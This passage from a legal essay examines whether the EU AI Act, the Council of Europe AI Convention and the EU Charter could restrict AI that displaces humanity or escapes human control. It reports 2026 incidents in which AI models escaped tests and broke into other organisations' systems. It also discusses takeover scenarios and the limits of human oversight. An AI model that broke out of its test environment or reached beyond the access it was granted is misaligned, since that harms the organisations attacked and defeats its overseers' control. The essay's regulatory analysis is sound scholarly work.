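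High-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without the safeguards in Article 14.

National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

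The postponement counts against the prohibitive reading. If inviolable dignity already required that people be able to stop such machines, legislators could hardly have suspended the requirement for 16 months to give companies more time. They seem to have treated it as an ordinary safety rule that they could introduce when industry was ready.

### Is the stop button a precedent?

Still, Article 14 helps a defender of the prohibitive reading. Once it applies, a company will not be able to lawfully sell a new high-risk system that nobody can stop, even if the system makes better decisions than its overseers. The defender can then argue that if software that sorts job applications needs a stop procedure, software that runs a government needs one even more.

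This is a good argument to put to legislators, but a court would struggle to accept it as a reading of the present Act. Legislators attached the duty to listed uses, and a judge cannot add "running a government" to the list. The Commission can add new uses, but only within the areas that Annex III already covers.

The purpose of Article 14 is also narrower than keeping humans in charge. It requires oversight in order to reduce risks to health, safety and rights. Most machinery sold in the EU has long needed an emergency stop for the same reason, and nobody thinks that rule settles whether humans should remain supreme over machines.

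The larger problem is that Article 14 applies to one system at a time. Suppose that by 2040 a country uses 10,000 high-risk AI systems to hire workers, mark exams, grant loans, allocate benefits and assist judges. Each has a trained, conscientious overseer who can switch it off. Other systems, which are not on the Act's high-risk list, set company strategy and draft most new laws. The country would comply fully with Article 14 even though AI systems make or shape nearly all of its important decisions.

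A country's people would also find it hard to reverse their reliance on AI. Each overseer can halt one system, but nobody has the job of deciding whether the country relies too heavily on all the systems together. Article 14 requires that a system can halt in a safe state, but it does not require society to be able to manage without it. If nobody remembers how to mark exams or allocate benefits without AI, halting the systems causes chaos.

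The human oversight duties are even further from covering peaceful replacement. An AI companion is not high-risk merely because millions of people prefer it to having a family. Even if it were, a stop button would not help, because users would not want to stop using it.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Whether a system is "effectively" overseen under Article 14 is an empirical question, because a person can be formally in charge of it and still miss most of its errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works in high-risk settings.

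The two approaches can produce opposite results. A recruitment system might wrongly reject 50 out of 1,000 good applicants. An assessor using a checklist would confirm that the overseer has been trained, can read the system's explanations and has a button to reverse its decisions. An experimenter could plant 50 known errors and count how many the overseer finds. If the overseer finds five, the system would still pass the checklist, but at that rate 45 of the 50 wrongly rejected applicants would stay rejected. The experimenter would also need to count how often the overseer overturns correct decisions, because an overseer who reversed every decision would catch every error.

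Human oversight is likely to work poorly in at least some settings. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. The Act addresses automation bias by enabling overseers to remain aware of it, but awareness may not be enough for someone who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day.

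*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there is "no evidence that it actually works". This is too sweeping as an argument against Article 14. Oversight may work for a slow system whose errors are obvious but fail for a fast one whose errors are subtle, so each use needs its own evidence. The objection is fair insofar as the legislators made oversight compulsory without specifying how many errors an overseer must catch.

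Human oversight becomes harder as AI improves. If a system errs once in 1,000 decisions, its overseer must stay alert through 999 correct ones to catch the error. If the overseer could not have done the work themselves, they may not recognise the error at all. A general rule of human control modelled on Article 14 could then leave people with formal authority over systems whose decisions they can no longer assess.

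### Systemic risk and "the society as a whole"

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are more relevant to displacement, because they depend on what a model can do rather than on a listed use. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it.

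artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

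This last phrase is probably the best wording in the Act for anyone who rejects the individual-rights reading. The legislators listed society separately from fundamental rights, so harm to society should mean more than many violations of individual rights. The definition could therefore cover a gradual transfer of political power to AI even if no citizen could show a personal injury. Society is not the same as humankind, but a risk that threatens humankind would threaten European society too.

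The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models. In another part of the recital, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the legislators state that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities, depend partly on its autonomy and can arise throughout its lifecycle. A court can properly use the recital to interpret "society as a whole", because the phrase is open wording in a binding article. The customs office in the cheese case had no such wording to interpret.

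Academic writers also use the term "systemic risk" broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks described in the research literature into 13 categories, including control, democracy and irreversible changes to human society. It does not assess how plausible each risk is.

The definition fits the killing scenario and loss of control, but not peaceful replacement. A shrinking population might count as harm to society, but the risk must also be *specific* to high-impact capabilities. If a modest model is good enough to be someone's companion, the risk does not come from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

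### The duty to assess and mitigate

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Companies can show that they comply by following the 2025 Code of Practice, which includes loss of control among the risks they must assess. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. They have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable.

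Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, which means reducing them, so it does not forbid a model merely because the model could contribute to displacement. But if a company had a model that nobody could control and found no safeguard that worked, it probably could not release the model and still comply. The duty would still let a company develop AI that replaces people in every job and office, as long as the company kept the systemic risks low enough. The people who assess the risk decide whether that future counts as a harm or a success, and the company makes the first assessment.

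### The power to restrict or recall a model

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (European Commission's *Article 91*). It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission's *Article 92*).

The strongest measures are in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models,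 block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

So the EU already has the legal power to take a dangerous model off its market without a court first recognising a dignity of humankind. The power is discretionary, however, because the Commission "may" act where that is necessary and appropriate. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, mentions a new tool for complaints to the AI Office, but Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to recall a model in response to a complaint.

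A recall also affects only the model's availability, so the developer can keep the model, study it and use it to build the next one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin whom Soares interviewed, says that a provider can claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider solves the safety problem. Such a restriction would do more to prevent a loss of control than removing a product from sale.

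### Enforcement since August 2026

Several incidents tested the new powers almost immediately. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. These were small losses of control that the developers had not intended.

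The AI Office had limited means to respond. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Office's powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mätzler writes that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Soares also writes that OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository.

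The Commission's language became stronger in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause to let safety research catch up, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

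In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

By early December the Commission had only asked questions in these two cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

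Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave the clearest political statement of the principle when she said in Dublin that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She then promised that companies would follow the AI Act, whose rules are narrower than her statement. The Act will require human oversight for high-risk systems from December 2027 and already requires risk management for the most capable models, but no article extends human control to all AI.

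### Models that are still in testing

The incidents also exposed a dispute about whether Article 55 applies before release. The Commission dates the duties from the start of pre-training and told Soares that they last until the model is retired. Article 55 supports the early start because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks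 during internal research.

A court could reconcile the two provisions by holding that the duties cover the development of any model the company later releases. This would give "development" in Article 55 a meaning without ignoring the exclusion. It would also bring most commercial models under the Act, since their developers train them to sell them. But a company that never intended to release its model could argue that the duties did not apply. The Commission would then need another argument, such as Pistillo's about internal use.

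Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. He told Soares that Europe should discourage irresponsible companies with clearer rules and dissuasive fines rather than ban research.

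## The Council of Europe AI Convention and its moratorium clause

The AI Act's ten bans do not cover displacement. However, Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's AI Convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or a moratorium (a temporary ban) on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI system that takes political power away from voters seems an obvious candidate for such a ban.

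### What the treaty covers

The purpose of Article 1, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), is to make activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because the article lists democracy separately from human rights, a party may have to act even when no particular person's rights are at stake.

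In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) counts planning, development and testing as parts of the lifecycle, along with use and retirement. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, so it carries less weight than the Explanations do for the EU Charter, but it is still good evidence of what the drafters meant. According to the report, no provision of the treaty is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations", which counts heavily against the prohibitive reading. If humankind had no right to continue before the treaty, the treaty did not create one.

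Under Article 3, the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which according to the explanatory report may include voluntary ones. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally.

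The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The AI Convention would therefore not cover an autonomous weapon that escaped its army's control, and neither would the AI Act.

The research exemption is narrower. It covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless their testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the incidents of summer 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and a test with that risk probably falls within the treaty. The explanatory report adds that once a system becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply too. A laboratory remains exempt if it never releases its system and keeps its tests harmless.

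### Dignity, autonomy and oversight

Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI. The EU Charter requires the authorities to protect dignity as well as respect it, but Article 7 does not use the word "protect".

The explanatory report describes dignity in terms of individuals. It says that AI should not dehumanise people, weaken their agency or treat them as mere "data points". It also says that upholding dignity means respecting the worth of "each individual", and that this concerns in particular how people should treat all human beings. The report describes autonomy as one aspect of dignity and says that autonomy requires individuals to have control over the use and impact of AI "in their lives". A person could have that control over the AI on their phone and the AI used by their doctor and employer, even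 in a country where AI systems made all the large decisions.

The report warns against making AI systems seem human in a way that interferes with human dignity. This warning is more useful for the case of peaceful replacement, because a government could cite it to restrict AI companions that pass for people. But many users would know that their companion is a machine and prefer it anyway, and their autonomy would count in favour of letting them keep it.

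Article 8 obliges parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. Its concept of oversight is much looser than that in Article 14 of the AI Act. The explanatory report lists ethical guidelines, audits and public consultations among its examples, and only encourages parties to provide for *human* oversight.

The explanatory report is stricter in its comments on Article 15, which concern AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. Where appropriate, such a system should have built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. People who worry about loss of control want something close to this, but it appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a procedural safeguard for people affected by a decision.

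### Article 16(4) word by word

Almost every phrase in the moratorium clause limits what it requires:

- **"Each Party"**: The duty falls on states and on the EU. A company cannot breach the clause.
- **"shall assess the need"**: "Shall" makes the duty binding, but it is a duty to assess. A party that honestly examines the matter and decides against a ban has complied.
- **"a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures"**: Even a party that sees a need to act can choose something milder, such as a licence or a safety test.
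- **"certain uses of artificial intelligence systems"**: The clause concerns what people do with AI. It does not mention developing a system or the system itself.
- **"where it considers such uses incompatible"**: Each party judges for itself. The explanatory report confirms this, and also leaves each party to decide whether an incompatible use requires a ban or another measure.
- **"human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law"**: Incompatibility with any one of the three is enough. Dignity is not on the list, so a party would have to rely on it as part of human rights.

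The word "uses" looks deliberate, because most of the treaty refers to "activities within the lifecycle", which includes development, and the drafters could have written that here too. A laboratory that trains a system capable of taking over a government has not yet used it for that purpose, so the clause may not cover the training.

The duty arises only once a party considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and even then the party must only assess whether to ban it. On its own, the clause would let a government conclude that a use of AI destroys democracy and then do nothing. But Article 16(3) requires measures that seek to ensure that the party adequately addresses harmful effects on these three values, and Article 4 requires it to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations. So a party that finds a use incompatible with democracy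 probably has to act, but the treaty does not say that it must ban the use.

The explanatory report treats bans as a last resort. A party should consider one only if a use poses an "unacceptable risk", and may need to examine carefully whether it can reduce that risk in other ways. The party should also review any ban and be able to lift it. The report also says governments should consider how long a harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it. This advice is more helpful on displacement, since an irreversible loss of control would then deserve attention even if it were unlikely.

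### How the clause became weaker

The first version was much stronger. In June 2022 the chair of the negotiating committee proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). It would itself have banned some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and public authorities' use of AI for purposes incompatible with the core values of democratic societies. It would also have required parties to be able to ban *systems* that posed an unacceptable risk, and to have efficient procedures for banning their "design, development and application".

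Article 5 of this draft came closer to a bar on displacement than anything in the final treaty. It would have required parties to ensure that nobody's AI research or development was "aimed at undermining or curtailing" fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a laboratory had announced that its next model would replace elected governments, its home state would have had to stop the project. But because the rule depended on the developer's aim, it would not have covered a company that accidentally lost control of a model it meant to sell as an office assistant.

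The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from January, dropped the list of banned practices. It still required parties to allow for a possible ban, but only on "certain applications", and only where the competent national authority considered a ban appropriate and necessary.

The Council of Europe's July *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) required parties to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, a ban or other measures against certain uses, and it added an exemption for research. Article 1 still named respect for human dignity as part of the treaty's purpose. By the December draft (Council of Europe, 2023), the negotiators had moved dignity from Article 1 into its own article. The duty to create mechanisms for bans remained, but in square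 brackets, which normally mark wording that negotiators have not agreed.

The duty to "assess the need" replaced the December wording before the negotiations ended in March 2024. The December wording would have required every party to have some legal means of banning or otherwise restricting a use that it considered incompatible with democracy. Now a party can complete its assessment even if none of its authorities has the power to impose a ban.

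Lawyers can use a treaty's drafting history to confirm what its text means. The negotiators had before them wording that banned practices outright and wording that covered development, and they adopted neither. They may have left both out mainly to reach agreement, since eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including the United States and Japan. PACE attributed the draft's "very general and abstract provisions" to the need to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova also connects the treaty's scope, including its treatment of private actors, to the negotiating setting. Even if the weak wording resulted from compromise, a court could hardly restore what the negotiators took out.

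### A government that considers loss of control undemocratic

Suppose the treaty is in force and Switzerland, which signed it in March 2025, has ratified it. Several cantons want AI systems to set their budgets and draft their laws, under contracts that no later parliament can cancel. The Swiss government considers this incompatible with the functioning of democracy.

It could easily defend that view. According to the explanatory report, democracy assumes that individuals can form opinions, act on them, and influence decisions made on their behalf. Under the contracts, Swiss voters could form any opinion they liked about the budget but could no longer influence it. The report also names checks and balances and effective oversight of the executive as things AI may put at risk.

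The government must then assess whether it needs a ban. It might find that a simpler rule is enough, such as one that lets every new parliament cancel the contracts. It might instead prohibit the contracts, or suspend them for five years while experts study them. Switzerland would comply with Article 16(4) in each case.

A laboratory in Zurich is developing the AI system that the cantons want to use. Article 16(4) does not require Switzerland to consider banning this work, because developing a system is not a use of it. Switzerland may still ban the work, since Article 22 lets parties grant wider protection than the treaty requires.

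If Norway examines the same kind of contract and finds it compatible with democracy, it also complies, because the clause depends on each party's own view. If Switzerland objected, the two countries would have to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The first draft had at least mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options.

The parties could respond through their conference, which may recommend how to interpret the treaty. It could recommend, for example, that parties treat any irrevocable transfer of political power to AI as incompatible with democracy. The recommendation would not be binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties should take it into account in good faith. This is probably the most realistic way for the parties to develop a common position on loss of control.

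### Whether democracy supports a ban better than dignity

Democracy is a better ground than dignity for a moratorium aimed at loss of control. Article 16(4) explicitly mentions democracy, and a government that relies on this ground does not have to identify a person whose dignity has suffered. If a parliament hands over its decisions to AI, it is clearly damaged as an institution, even if each citizen has lost very little.

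Article 5(1) strengthens this argument by requiring parties to adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions. A parliament that cannot pass a budget without an AI system nobody understands has arguably lost its independence, even if all its members are human and nobody has broken the law. Article 5(2) protects individuals' participation in public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Together these provisions would give a government good reason to refuse AI systems the vote, since enough copies could outvote all humans.

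Article 5(1) covers AI systems that someone *uses* to undermine democracy, as when a party leader floods an election with false videos. It is less clear that anyone has used a system for that purpose if it seizes power against the wishes of its developer and users. A court could reasonably interpret "used" to include such a case, because it would be strange to protect parliament from a politician with an AI system but not from the system itself.

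Consent is a harder problem, because a majority might vote to let AI govern, and the explanatory report lists majority rule among the features of democracy. The best answer is that a democracy must also let the next majority change its mind, so a transfer of power that nobody can undo is undemocratic however many people voted for it. This answer does not cover a transfer that people could undo but never want to.

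The democracy ground adds little in the other two scenarios. If AI kills people, the human rights ground is enough, because the right to life is a human right. If humanity dwindles peacefully, democracy may survive almost to the end, since a country with 8,000 inhabitants can hold free elections. Dignity, as the explanatory report describes it, does not require a next generation either. The report's warning about AI systems that seem human might justify rules for AI companions, but these rules would protect their users.

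The democracy ground therefore avoids the main objection to the dignity argument, which is that dignity belongs to individuals, but only in one scenario. It also protects a system of government rather than the human species. For example, a dictator who kept firm control of every AI system would plainly violate the treaty, even though this would satisfy someone who cares only about human control.

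### The human species in the Oviedo Convention

If the drafters had wanted to protect humankind as such, they could have borrowed wording from the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention on biology and medicine. Its preamble refers to the need to respect the human being "both as an individual and as a member of the human species".

The explanatory report on the AI Convention lists the Oviedo Convention among the main human rights treaties, so the drafters knew of it. Yet the AI Convention never mentions the human species, and the explanatory report mentions it only in a footnote that rejects theories of human "races" because all human beings belong to the same species.

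This omission supports the individual-rights reading but does not prove it. The drafts of 2022 and 2023 do not contain the Oviedo phrase either, so there is no sign that anyone proposed it and was turned down. The negotiators also faced pressure to keep the text acceptable to states such as the United States and Japan, which have not joined the Oviedo Convention.

The phrase would not have been enough for a ban anyway. Like the German constitutional court's sentence about the *Gattungswesen*, it concerns the human being as a member of the species, which is not quite the same as giving the species a right to survive. It also appears in the Oviedo Convention's preamble, whereas that convention's real protection against changes to the species comes from its articles, above all the one that forbids altering the genome of a person's descendants. The AI Convention has no comparable article about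 creating successors to humanity.

The parties could still add an express ban on AI successors, because the preamble to the AI Convention provides for further instruments on specific issues. The Oviedo Convention is a good precedent. In January 1998, nine months after opening that convention for signature, the Council of Europe opened a protocol to it that prohibits cloning human beings. A protocol on AI successors could cover development as well as use, but it would bind only the states that ratified it.

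### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024 and took almost two years to ratify it. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that members consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The member states' governments approved the convention in April through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). According to the Council of Europe (2026), the EU ratified it on 15 May at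 a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova.

Once the fifth signatory ratifies, three full months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. A fifth ratification on 15 December 2026, for example, would bring the treaty into force on 1 April 2027.

Some websites wrongly state that the Convention has been in force since 1 November 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) includes this claim and names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The Dutch database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and that France has not signed.

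No EU member state has signed separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that only the EU should become a party, because the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act that the EU has exclusive power to conclude it. The three ratifications by Council of Europe member states will therefore probably have to come from the 19 that are outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

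### The treaty in EU law

Once the Convention enters into force, it will bind the EU institutions and the member states under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It will rank below the EU treaties and the Charter but above the AI Act.

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act. The declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It does not mention companies that are still developing them.

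The research exemptions in the treaty and the AI Act differ, although the European Commission described them as aligned. The treaty covers dangerous tests of unreleased systems, but it is disputed whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply before release. If a court found that they do not, the EU would probably still have to address the risks of such tests, because Article 3 of the treaty requires it to address risks from private actors throughout the lifecycle. Safety rules for laboratories would be enough, so the EU would not have to ban the research.

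Since the EU is the party to the treaty, the EU itself will have the duty under Article 16(4) to assess the need for a ban. The Commission must already review the AI Act's list of prohibited practices every year, and could probably fulfil this duty in the same review. But the treaty would add a requirement to consider a ban if the EU decided that some use of AI was incompatible with the functioning of democracy, even if that use violated no one's individual rights.

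Judges could also use the treaty to interpret the AI Act, because they read EU legislation in line with the EU's international agreements as far as possible. For example, a judge could cite the treaty's provisions on democracy as a reason to count the loss of democratic control as "significant harm", which the Act's ban on manipulation requires, and as an effect on "the society as a whole", which the Act's definition of systemic risk covers.

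Getting the AI Act annulled for failing to ban displacement would be much harder. The Court of Justice reviews EU legislation against an international agreement only if the relevant provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise. In *Z* (2014), an Irish teacher who had become a mother through surrogacy sought paid leave and relied on the UN convention on disability rights, which the EU has joined. The Court held that it could not test an EU directive against that convention, because the convention's obligations depended on further measures by its parties. Article 16(4) is even less precise, since it lets each party decide whether a use of AI is a problem and what to do about it.

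The treaty also would not help a member state that wanted to go further than the EU. Article 22 lets parties grant wider protection, but Austria is not a party, and the AI Act would still limit what it could ban.

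## Whether Charter rights bind private AI developers

The AI Convention leaves governments to deal with private companies, and the EU Charter seems to do the same. Article 51(1), which FRA's *Article 51* reproduces, addresses the Charter to the EU's institutions and bodies, and to the member states "only when they are implementing Union law", but does not mention companies.

Since 2018, however, the Court of Justice has let people rely on a few Charter rights in lawsuits against private employers. Lawyers call this *horizontal effect*, as opposed to the vertical relationship between a state and its citizens. If Article 1, which protects human dignity, had horizontal effect, it might forbid a company to build AI that would supplant humanity, and a judge could enforce the ban without new legislation.

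### Four lawsuits against employers

In these cases, workers and unions turned to the Charter to fill a gap in EU directives. If a state fails to carry out a directive properly, a worker can rely on it against a public employer but not against a private one.

In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a union could not use Article 27 of the Charter, the right of workers to information and consultation, against a private association. The French association had contested the appointment of a union representative on the grounds that it had too few employees. French law did not count people on subsidised contracts meant to help them into work, although an EU directive required employers to count them. Because the association was private, the union relied on Article 27 as well as the directive. But Article 27 grants this right only under the conditions laid down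 in EU and national law. The Court inferred from this, as a commentary from King's College London explains, that the article needs more specific legislation to be fully effective.

Prechal (2020), a Court of Justice judge writing in a personal capacity, describes the cases that followed in *Horizontal direct effect of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU*. In *Egenberger* (2018), a Protestant organisation in Germany was hiring someone to write a report on racial discrimination. It shortlisted Vera Egenberger but did not interview her, apparently because she belonged to no Protestant church. German courts checked only whether such a religious requirement was plausible. The Court of Justice held that they had to review the requirement properly, and that Egenberger could rely directly on the Charter's ban on discrimination and its right to effective judicial protection.

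*Bauer and Willmeroth* (2018) concerned two German widows whose husbands had died before taking all their annual leave. Both women asked for payment instead, but under German law the entitlement ended with the worker's death. One husband had worked for the city of Wuppertal and the other for a private employer, Volker Willmeroth. According to FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-569/16 and C 570/16 Judgment*, the widow of the city's employee could rely on both the Working Time Directive and Article 31(2) of the Charter, which guarantees paid annual leave. The other widow could rely only on the Charter, which was enough for her claim against a private employer.

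The Court decided *Max-Planck* (2018) on the same day. Tetsuji Shimizu claimed payment for unused leave when his contract with the Max Planck Society ended, and the society replied that the leave had lapsed under German law. The Court held that Article 31(2) bound the society too, and that leave does not lapse merely because a worker never asked for it.

### What the Court requires

In *Egenberger*, the Court described the ban on religious discrimination as "sufficient in itself" to give individuals a right against one another "in a field covered by EU law" (FRA's *CJEU Case C-414/16 / Judgment*). Prechal explains that such a right must be mandatory, meaning nobody can contract out of it, and unconditional, meaning a court can apply it without further legislation. It must also by its nature entail an obligation for another private party. A right to paid leave, for example, is meaningless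 unless the employer has to grant it.

In practice, the requirement that a Charter right be unconditional matters most. Costamagna and Grossio (2026), in *Fundamental Rights and the Horizontal Enforcement of the EU Labour Legislation*, find that the requirement that it be mandatory has never decided a case. The Court mainly checks whether the right's wording makes it depend on other laws, as Article 27's does. Critics object that the Charter's drafters could not have foreseen how much such wording would matter.

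Article 1 of the Charter easily passes this check. It declares dignity inviolable without referring to national laws or practices, and the Court recognised dignity as a general principle of EU law in *Omega*. A recent judgment shows that courts can apply Article 1 to real facts. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Court found a breach of Article 1 for the first time. Hungary had restricted minors' access to LGBTI content through a law that associated LGBTI people with paedophilia and treated them as a threat to society. But the defendant was a state, and the victims were an identifiable group of living people.

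However, a right worded without conditions can still be too vague to apply. Article 31(2) also gives workers an unconditional right to a maximum number of working hours and to rest periods, yet Prechal notes that the Court considers further legislation necessary for these rights.

Article 1, on human dignity, may be similar. A judge needs no statute to see that a company violates dignity if it tortures people, although Article 4 of the Charter already covers torture. A rule against building AI that would displace humanity is much harder to derive from Article 1. The judge would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, how likely displacement must be, whether the rule covers research or only large training runs, and whether peaceful replacement counts.

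The details in the leave cases came from legislation. Article 31(2) does not specify how much leave workers get, but the directive sets a minimum of four weeks. Costamagna and Grossio argue that the Court regularly uses directives to make Charter rights more concrete, although it has never admitted this.

The AI Act, the obvious source of detailed rules on AI, contains no rule against displacement. Because it is a regulation, it already binds companies, so the Charter isn't needed to fill the gap left by a directive, which does not itself bind them. The Charter helped workers in the employment cases enforce rules that legislators had already written, whereas a court ruling against an AI developer would have to derive the rule from the word "dignity" itself.

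### The argument over private duties

Some arguments for horizontal effect apply well to AI developers. Prechal observes that power has shifted from states to private organisations, and that people need protection from whoever has the power. This describes a company training superintelligence better than it describes most employers. Prechal also expects that more Charter rights might bind individuals, and mentions bodily integrity and the bans on torture and slavery, but not Article 1 on dignity. A more far-reaching academic argument is that most Charter rights need legislation before they bind private parties, but dignity does not, because it is inseparable from being human.

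Rossi (2019), another judge at the Court, finds an argument for horizontal effect in the preamble's "responsibilities and duties" to other people, the human community and future generations. The preamble addresses those who enjoy Charter rights, and companies enjoy some of them, such as the freedom to conduct a business. It is therefore a better basis for binding companies than for obliging legislators, but it doesn't specify what companies must do.

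Two Advocates General opposed horizontal effect altogether, as Costamagna and Grossio recount. Verica Trstenjak argued in 2011 that Article 51(1) addresses only the EU and its member states. The Court rejected this argument in the leave cases, holding that Article 51(1) does not systematically rule out duties for individuals.

Michal Bobek's 2018 objection is harder to answer. He argued that bills of rights are abstract and usually need legislation before courts can apply them, and that imposing them directly on private parties invites "extreme forms of judicial creativity". He was writing about *Cresco*, in which an employee of an Austrian detective agency sought the extra pay for working on Good Friday that members of four churches received. The Court ruled against the agency, and the sum was easy to determine because Austrian law already granted it to those members. A judge asked to decide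 which AI systems nobody may build would have no such benchmark.

For AI, the general disagreement about horizontal effect matters less than the lack of a precise rule, because even a court that fully accepted Prechal's and Rossi's arguments would have to formulate the ban.

### A lawsuit against a training run

Suppose the Paris company starts training the model it announced as humanity's successor, and a teacher in Lyon asks a French court to stop the training.

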